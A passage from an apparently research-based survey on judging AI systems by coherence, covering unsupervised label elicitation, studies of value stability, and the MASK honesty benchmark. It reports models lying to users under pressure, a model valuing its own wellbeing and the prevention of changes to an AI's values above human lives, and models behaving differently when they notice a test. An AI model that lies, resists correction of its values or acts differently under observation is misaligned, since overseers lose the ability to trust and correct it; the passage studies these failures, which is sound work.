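2. Pick another item, preferably one with logical links to items that already have labels, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
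3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two items and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Compute the change in the score, Δ. Keep the new labels if the score rose. If it fell, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.
5. Repeat. An item can come up again, so the algorithm can correct its early mistakes.

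At the starting temperature of 10, the algorithm accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time, which gives the search a chance to escape from a poor set of labels early on. At the final temperature of 0.01, it practically never accepts such a change.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The logical rules allow four labelings of these claims. Mutual predictability is higher for the two that treat lying and hacking alike, and the one that labels both harmful scores highest because the pretrained model has learned how people use the word "harmless". ICM can therefore choose a direction where CCS can't, but it relies on information from human text to do so.

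The results were very good. The table compares models that Wen and colleagues trained or prompted with different labels, along with the best CCS probe. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
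| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Pick the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per item) | 53.0% |
| Pick the blog post written by a man | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

Of these tasks, the blog task most resembles supervising a superhuman system. Five human annotators judged only 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 80% for the model. No annotator picked both A over B and B over A, so a supervisor who checked only for logical conflicts would have found nothing wrong with the human labels.

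Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Models did better with the ICM labels, perhaps because these match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors also fit that understanding, and another coherence check on the same model would probably miss them.

A test of ICM at commercial scale used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A reward model was trained on these labels, and an assistant was then trained on the reward model's scores. Judged by another Anthropic reward model, the assistant matched, on average, one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. In a direct comparison of the two reward models, the one trained on human labels did better on average.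 On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to guessing, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. So human labels can still add information that the search for coherence doesn't find.

The researchers also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem points to that preference. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues conclude that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the algorithm gives them only limited control over the resulting model.

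### Simpler methods that do almost as well

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the search for coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's authors, tried procedures that need much less computation on the same four datasets in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label came within one percentage point of showing it several with correct labels. Presumably the model could already do the task, and the example only showed it what kind of answer to give.

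On mathematics, the model reached about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones. It helped here to use "bootstrapping", in which the model labels some items and then uses those labels as worked examples for labelling more. Another simple method was to remove the logical conflicts from the model's direct answers and train it on the rest. This almost matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and mathematics, but not for TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that coming close to correct labels on such datasets isn't a very demanding test.

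They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA revealed information about the correct labels. It allowed two answers to the same question to have the same label only if their correct labels were the same. If the model had high confidence in the label of one answer, the rule could therefore determine the labels of all the others. This may have inflated the 90.9%, but probably not by much, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any logical rules.

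Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 items. Only someone with an answer key could have seen the peak and stopped the search there.

### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they would be in real use. In a typical benchmark, no feature is more prominent than truth, about half of the training examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

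They compared unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalization, where a model is trained on an easy task that people can label in the hope that what it learns carries over to a hard one. Their easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tested Llama 3.1 models and used bootstrapping instead of ICM, because bootstrapping takes far less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. The results therefore apply to ICM only indirectly.

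| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more prominent than truth | Choose the correct one of two mathematics solutions after reading that a professor favors one of them, picked at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Nearly all training examples are of one kind | Train on mostly correct solutions, or on mostly safe computer commands | Mixed on mathematics, mostly poor at spotting malicious commands |
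| Some questions have no factual answer | Mix mathematics solutions with statements of political values | Similar confidence on both |

The professor's opinion lowered accuracy more than superficial features did. When the researchers gave one solution extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2.

 

Another test used real political statements with no planted cue. The question was whether each statement was factually correct. The answers from nearly every method, including the probe trained on the easy task, matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only ensembles of one type of probe avoided this.

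The results for one-sided training sets are harder to explain. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in the last word. CCS did get much worse in this case. By the same argument, it should also fail when every solution is wrong, but there it did at least as well as on a balanced set.

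For questions without a factual answer, the researchers used claims such as that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions, which are right or wrong, and middling scores to claims like this. They measured how much of the total variance in the scores came from the spread within the mathematics solutions. That share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of item alike, and it approaches 100% if the political claims cluster in the middle. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A supervisor would thus get confident verdicts on matters of value that look just like verdicts on matters of fact. (The discussion of values below covers the use of ICM on moral judgements.)

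Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the probes. They combined up to 256 probes in an ensemble, in case some of them had found the truth, and they added labelled examples from the easy task to steer the search away from irrelevant concepts. Both helped in some cases. The probe trained only on the easy task was also the best at spotting malicious commands with the larger Llama model, since the mix of the other training examples couldn't affect it. But no method did well on all three challenges, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the unsupervised probes' direction, which is help the probes wouldn't get in real use.

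### Truth or the most prominent concept

The two camps disagree less than it may seem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM can elicit only concepts that are "salient", or prominent, to the pretrained model. The evidence from Alice, COPA and the political statements supports this description better than the claim that coherence finds truth. The camps still disagree about how often truth is the most prominent concept on the questions that matter.

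*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical case for optimism. It defines the coherence χ of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set, and shows that ICM maximizes a closely related quantity. In the paper's example, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair, even though mustard is the more likely choice for burgers and ketchup for fries when each is considered separately. In the same way, a popular and consistent set of false beliefs could have higher coherence than the truth.

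They prove that coherence limits how far a set of answers can do worse on new questions than on labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|accuracy − accuracy on N labelled questions| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

For a set of answers with χ = −10 and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most 11 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and at most 36 points with 100. Without labels, there is no limit on the difference, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that case. They also attribute the supervision to the model's pretraining, so the method works to the extent that the pretrained model already gives the true answers a high probability. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) goes further and treats internal consistency as a powerful proxy for a model's quality, but that can hold only where the pretrained model meets this condition.

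The TruthfulQA results are encouraging, because ICM mostly rejected popular misconceptions. But people have written a great deal to debunk those misconceptions, and a pretrained model's training data probably includes much of it. No such text exists for errors that nobody has noticed. In those cases, what is true differs from what well-informed people believe, and the second concept may well be more prominent in the model. Success on benchmarks can't show which concept a method has found, since both give the same labels wherever people know the answer.

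This is also why a failure could easily go unnoticed. People would use unsupervised elicitation where they have no correct labels, so they couldn't measure its accuracy. A consistency check wouldn't help either, because the method has already selected its answers for consistency. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Suppose the method has learned to recognise conduct that looks respectable instead of conduct that is legal. Its answers would be consistent, and correct in the obvious cases that people can check, but it would classify the well-disguised crimes it was meant to find as legal.

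## Values: stable across contexts, and whether they are good

Value stability is a relation among a model's outputs, so internal checks suit it better than they suit accuracy, calibration or honesty. One conflicting pair of answers refutes perfect stability. Ordinary sampling can also support a claim of stability, since each new context in which the model keeps its priorities makes it less likely that those priorities change often.

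A tester still has to look beyond internal coherence to decide which differences between contexts should change the model's answer, and to check that the test contexts resemble those in which people will use the model.

### Which changes count as a fault

Most people who find euthanasia morally acceptable also think it should be legal. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* therefore counts a model as inconsistent if it answers differently when asked whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal, although the paper allows that someone might oppose euthanasia morally without wanting a ban. A model that answers differently may be drawing this distinction or may just be wavering, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

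Assigning a model a role raises a similar problem. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models shift their priorities towards one party in a dilemma when prompted to take that party's perspective. A user needs this shift when asking for help arguing a tenant's side of a dispute, but not when asking for an impartial opinion.

Suppose a tester has settled these questions and draws 3,000 contexts at random from a model's real conversations. The tester puts the same question about values in each one and always gets the same answer. If the answer changes in a share p of all such contexts, the probability of seeing no change is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at

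p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the answer changes in at most about one context in a thousand. For a system that has a million conversations a day, that could still mean about a thousand changed answers a day. To lower the bound to one in ten thousand, the tester would need about 30,000 contexts without a change.

The bound applies only to the distribution the contexts were sampled from. Suppose a model's priorities change whenever it controls a company's payments, and this happens in one in 100,000 conversations in that distribution. A sample of 3,000 will miss all of them 97% of the time. If a bank later uses the model and 20% of its conversations give the model control of payments, its priorities will change in those conversations, although the bound was correct for the original distribution. Users who want a model to misbehave also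 choose their contexts deliberately, so a random sample provides little evidence about those contexts. And no sample of test contexts is representative if the model acts differently when it notices a test, a problem discussed under honesty below.

Small samples are weak evidence that a model's verdicts are stable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five families of recent models for moral verdicts on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Qwen3.5-397B gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs, and no other model changed its verdict on more than one. By the same formula, a model that changes no verdicts across ten pairs could still have a rate of change as high as 26%.

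### How stable the answers are

Early studies disagreed about whether language models have stable values. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found them fairly consistent. It used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and measured inconsistency on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a complete reversal. On related questions about controversial American topics, Llama 3 averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. The model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia but 0 on women's rights, and people's consistency varied between topics in much the same way.

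Kovač and colleagues found large differences between models. The correlation between a model's rankings of ten basic values after chats on different topics was 0.84 for the best model, a version of Mixtral, but only 0.17 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. For comparison, a study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found a correlation of 0.59. Kovač and colleagues warn that this comparison favors the models, because the human correlation was measured across eight years of life and the models' only across changes of conversation topic.

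They also had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and checked whether the characters kept their order on each value, such as whether one remained more benevolent than another. As the chats grew from 3 messages to 43, the correlation measuring this fell from 0.42 to 0.15 for Mixtral. Each character's ranking of the ten values stayed about as stable as before, because the characters had drifted towards similar priorities. A tester who looked only at each character's ranking would have missed the change.

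Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) were more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). An evaluator could therefore mistake the effect of a questionnaire's layout for a cultural leaning.

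Recent work helps explain why the studies disagree, since the result depends heavily on what the tester changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 verdicts on everyday dilemmas from four models. Surface changes to the text reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is hardly more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same question again. Telling the same story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%. The method of asking for a verdict mattered even more. A model gave the same verdict under all three methods tested in only 35.7% of cases.

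Repeated sampling can also exaggerate how unstable values are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were asked each question in a subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, five times and gave inconsistent answers to over half of them. A person with firm principles might also be unsure which emoji to pick.

### Preferences that fit together

Questionnaires mostly ask about one value at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favors it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and

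P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Such utilities predicted choices better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

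Some of the values were unwelcome. The utilities implied that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Both findings come from the same kind of choices that made the models look coherent.

Khan and colleagues object that the method forced GPT-4o to choose. When they added an option to express no preference, it picked that option in every comparison between the lives of people from 11 countries. When they removed the option, it ranked the countries again. They argue that such answers result largely from how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves noted that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. Which format matters more depends on the intended use. Forced choices are relevant to a system that has to allocate a scarce medicine, because it can't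 always abstain. A system that only gives advice can treat the groups as equal.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences survive a change of task, using over 1.2 million choices from five models. Some prompts contained only the question, and others asked it as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how democratic they are or how cool their people are. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons between contexts. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

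In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events and AI systems. Their overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But an average of 60.8% of outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rate between two outcomes (the ratio of their utilities) typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

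Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's own priorities changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted. A school essay might call for an unusual argument, which would make the change less worrying. Their results still undermine any claim about a model's exchange rates that rests on a single context, even if that context is the bare question, which was the second most unusual of the five.

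*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found problems even within one context. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. The model passes for a given ladder and statement if its probability of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

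| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning before the choice helped the GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one, so these results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. The models could identify the better step, since they chose the higher of two steps 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

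The test is strict, because a model fails if its probability of choosing a version dips even slightly at any of the seven steps. It can also be too lenient. A model that rejects all seven versions passes, since its probability of choosing them never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices depended relatively little on the step.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a lot in value, while neighboring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. Together, the studies suggest that models have a fairly stable rough order of priorities, with saving lives well above receiving money, but that their judgements between outcomes of similar value are much less stable. A supervisor can probably rely on the rough order, but difficult decisions are often between outcomes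 close in value.

### Stated values and values in action

All these studies measure what a model says it prefers. People who give an AI system a task care more about what it will do, which often differs from what it says. *STONIC* (2026) had models endorse values one at a time and then choose between conflicting values. The endorsements predicted the choices in only 10 of the 35 configurations tested. In the role-playing experiments by Kovač and colleagues, characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more coins to a beggar, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral.

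*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a modest match between questionnaire answers and choices in concrete scenarios, for both people and models. But people have had longer to learn how far to trust each other's stated values than a model's.

The gap also appears when a model moves from answering questions to using tools. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks in a simulated environment, and the values they showed differed strikingly between the two formats. Having a model reason about its values first doesn't reliably help. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which covers 4,941 scenarios, models still wrote dialogue that didn't match their stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

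Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it says it prefers. They first estimated the preferences of seven models and found them highly coherent, with utilities that correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

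| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no measurable difference to the quality of their work. The other rows show that the models could vary this quality and that the judges could detect it. This is somewhat reassuring about preferences such as valuing some lives more than others, which may have little influence outside the questions that reveal them. But good preferences had no more influence than bad ones. The experiment measured only effort, and a model might still act on its preferences when a task requires it to choose directly between outcomes.

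Comparing what a model says with what it does can't show which of the two reflects its real values, or whether it has any. What the model does matters more to most supervisors, so they should sample contexts in which it acts.

### Stable values can be bad

Even perfect stability in both words and deeds wouldn't show that a model's values are good. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, give a practical example. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that the model itself judged to be better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. It also sided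 with the narrator of a conflict from both points of view about as often as before, in 44.0% of cases compared with 45.3%. (Training can also make bad traits more stable, as the discussion of training for consistency explains.)

The judgements on fables in this experiment could be compared with a reference answer, but it is harder to say what would make values correct. David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can find fault with beliefs but not with basic preferences. In his example, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference may be monstrous but needn't have made a logical mistake.

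Utility theory supports Hume's view. Reversing every preference in a coherent set replaces each utility u with −u. The reversed set still has no cycles, and it still values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes if the original did. A model that prefers to save as many lives as possible and one that prefers to end as many as possible therefore get the same score on these tests of coherence. The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues could distinguish the two models, but only because people and other models had judged in advance which end of each ladder was better.

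Allan Gibbard made the same point in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999) by imagining an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has all the facts, draws every inference correctly and never wavers, so he would pass any consistency check.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses several of these "ideally coherent eccentrics". One, invented by Derek Parfit, cares about pain in the usual way except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Many philosophers take such cases to show that some preferences are mistaken however coherent they are. Street instead accepts that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it starts from. She also thinks that a truly coherent eccentric would be very unlike any human being.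 Real people who enjoy cruelty usually care about other things too, so greater coherence might well make them kinder. An AI model may not have the same mixture of values, so we can't assume that greater coherence would make it kinder too.

### When coherence is what correctness consists in

Some philosophers believe coherence can do more than this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a method called reflective equilibrium. We begin with our judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. For example, someone who condemns cruelty to dogs but not to pigs may look for a relevant difference, fail to find one, and change their mind about pigs. In wide reflective equilibrium, we also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

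On a modest reading, this is just the best way to find out what is right. Constructivists go further and hold that moral truths don't exist independently of the standpoint or procedure from which people construct them. On that view, asking whether a judgement that survives ideal reflection is also correct makes little sense, like asking whether the winner of a properly run election really won. This would be an important difference between values and facts, because a coherent system of beliefs can be wrong about whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but there would be no independent moral fact for ideally coherent judgement to miss.

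In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, because it is what makes their ends worth pursuing. Consistency then requires them to value humanity in other people too. If she is right, Caligula isn't coherent, and a deep enough check would expose the conflict in his values. Michael Smith similarly argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully informed people with maximally coherent desires would end up wanting the same things. Gibbard uses Caligula to reply to Korsgaard. He doubts that valuing my own humanity commits me to valuing yours. This is the weakest step in her argument, since Caligula can treat his own aims as important without granting that anyone else's are.

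Even if Korsgaard is right, existing tests wouldn't be enough. They check whether preferences form cycles or change with the wording, while her argument concerns everything that valuing something commits an agent to. A model can pass every test in this section without having compared its principles with its judgements, let alone with the best arguments against those principles.

Rawls's method also starts from more than coherence. It uses considered judgements, the ones we make confidently and in conditions that favor good judgement. It excludes judgements we made when upset or frightened, or when we stood to gain from the answer. Some considered judgements, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust, serve as provisional fixed points that any acceptable theory has to fit.

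This selection gives the starting judgements some credibility of their own, much as C. I. Lewis required of his witnesses. Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that without such credibility, making our moral convictions coherent would be no better than choosing one coherent set of fictions over another. Considered judgements partly answer Brandt, because they come from conditions in which people tend to judge well. But this assumes that we can recognise those conditions, and feeling calm and confident is not enough to identify them, since Caligula would presumably feel that way about his judgements too.

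A supervisor who applies this method to a model has to decide whose considered judgements to start from. Human judgements are outside evidence, and to use the model's own, the supervisor has to know whether the model made them in good conditions. A model that got higher rewards in training for a certain moral opinion is a little like a judge who stands to gain from a verdict, and the supervisor can't detect that influence from the model's answers alone.

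Reflective equilibrium does give coherence a role. People can revise their judgements, and a model that is better than they are at spotting conflicts could show them where their judgements clash. They might then change their minds for good reasons, but those reasons would come from the model's argument. The model's own coherence wouldn't establish that its values are good.

### Eliciting moral judgements by coherence

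*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, comes close to showing what a model's moral judgements look like when they are as coherent as possible. The paper applies Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, to moral questions, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical item is the claim that it's polite to quit a job with no notice, which must be labelled true or false.

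On a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgements, the ICM labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the chat versions of the models and about as accurate as models trained on human labels. Results varied on ETHICS, a set of scenarios based on several moral theories. For the smallest Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are.

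A third test used statements about whether members of 213 social groups have various human rights. The pretrained models made errors on 12.0% of the statements and the chat models on 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have considerable moral reasoning ability that needs little human teaching to bring out.

These figures measure agreement with people's judgements. Norm Bank presents its crowdworkers' answers as a record of what they thought, not as a moral standard. ETHICS uses short scenarios written by crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and keeps only those on which most raters agreed, for instance four out of five. An accuracy of 81% on Norm Bank therefore means that the labels matched the crowdworkers' opinions 81% of the time. If the crowd was wrong and the model was right, the benchmark counted that as an error.

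In the human rights test, the correct answer is that every group has every right. This is a good moral standard, but some of the statements are about the world as it is, such as that poor people have the right to own property. A model may reject such a statement because it is prejudiced or because some governments don't respect the right. All the models made fewer errors on statements that people should have the right.

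The experiment is good evidence that coherence can recover widely shared moral opinions from a pretrained model. This is useful because those opinions are enough for most everyday decisions. The experiment can't show whether coherence finds moral truth where it differs from common opinion, because the ETHICS items exclude most disputed cases and the Norm Bank answers are common opinion. As with facts, ICM finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, and for moral questions this is probably what counts as right in most of its training text.

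If a model were trained only on the writings of a slaveholding society, a defender of reflective equilibrium could hope that coherence would favor the abolitionists, because the society's other beliefs about cruelty and freedom support their case. ICM might find those connections, but it might just as well label slavery acceptable because that is the view in most of the texts. In Rawls's method, a firmly held judgement that slavery is wrong can overturn the principles that conflict with it. ICM has no such step and tends to drop any label that the others don't predict.

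## Honesty: comparing what a system says with what it believes

A model can be honest even if its beliefs are false and its values are bad. To judge its honesty, a supervisor only needs to compare what it said with what it believed at the time. An internal check may still not be enough, because a model's outputs contain only its statements. The supervisor has to infer its beliefs, usually from other statements by the same model, which may be dishonest too.

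Suppose a company that sells heaters uses a model to answer its customers. A tester asks the model in a neutral setting whether one of the heaters is safe. The company then instructs the model to protect sales, and the tester asks again while posing as a customer.

| Model | What it believes | Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid model | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes |
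| Caught liar | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | No |
| Persuaded model | Unsafe, until the instructions change its mind | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| Guesser | Nothing definite | Varies | Safe | No, though it isn't lying |
| Mistaken model | Safe | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Steady liar | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | No |

A model that is sincerely mistaken and a model that lies consistently can give the same answers, so comparing the answers can't tell them apart. Nor can it distinguish a model that contradicts itself because it lied from one that was persuaded to change its mind. Two contradictory answers can't both be accurate, but the model may have believed each one when it gave it.

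### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to rule out the innocent explanations for a conflict as far as possible. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with some other goal, and record its statement S.
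2. Ask a neutral question about the claim three times. For yes/no claims, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. If the neutral answers all agree, treat them as the model's belief B. Otherwise, record that it has no belief.
4. Have another language model work out what each answer implies about the claim, and let a program compare S with B.

Repeating the questions mostly keeps the benchmark from mistaking confusion for lying. A model that answered yes/no questions at random would give five matching answers only one time in 16. Its answer under pressure would then contradict them half the time, so the benchmark would wrongly record a lie in about 3% of cases. To avoid changing the model's beliefs, the researchers left out prompts that claim to present new evidence. They also left out matters of opinion and obvious fiction.

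*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the user asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another, the model has told a falsehood and must decide whether to stand by it. A third gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The neutral questions are left out of this third kind because the prompt supplies the facts. Prompts about widely documented facts make up 20.6% of the examples, according to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build the benchmark.

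With T for the correct answer, the two scores are

honesty = 1 − P(S contradicts B),

accuracy = P(B matches T).

Only accuracy uses T, so the honesty score doesn't require an answer key. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten they list, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (rank correlation −0.60).

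The honesty score is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie. Evading the question or having no consistent belief doesn't count as lying, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet either evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

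A model can also score higher because it is less coherent. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 of 100 claims and lies about 20 of them, while a large model has consistent beliefs about 90 and lies about 30. The large model lies about a smaller share of the claims it has consistent beliefs about (33% against 40%), but its honesty score is lower (70% against 80%). Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often, which may explain part of the negative correlation between computing power and honesty.

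Large differences between models are probably real, but small ones mean little because the automatic verdicts matched the researchers' labels in only 86.4% of 150 cases. Models that gave honest actions a higher utility, estimated from forced choices as in Mazeika and colleagues' work, tended to lie less. Ren and colleagues report in their summary that a plain instruction to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, though models still lied in many cases.

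After GPT-4o had answered, the researchers also removed the pressure and asked whether its previous reply was truthful. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the benchmark detects lies, but it still only compares the model's own answers with each other, and a model that lied consistently would presumably deny having lied.

Lying also requires an intention that someone should believe the statement. MASK doesn't test for this intention, because it uses prompts for which the output could plausibly deceive someone. This matters when interpreting a result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports a lower honesty rate on MASK than for the other Claude models since Mythos Preview. The drop came from instructions that asked for false claims, such as that NASA faked the moon landing or that aliens built the pyramids.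 In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but complied because it judged the harm to be low.

Whether that is lying depends on who reads the result. A ghostwriter who writes a conspiracy theorist's speech doesn't deceive the client, but the audience may believe the speech. An automated audit in the same report found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest with users than earlier models. A supervisor who cares about being deceived personally should therefore weigh the audit more heavily than the MASK score.

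### Reporting what a human would believe

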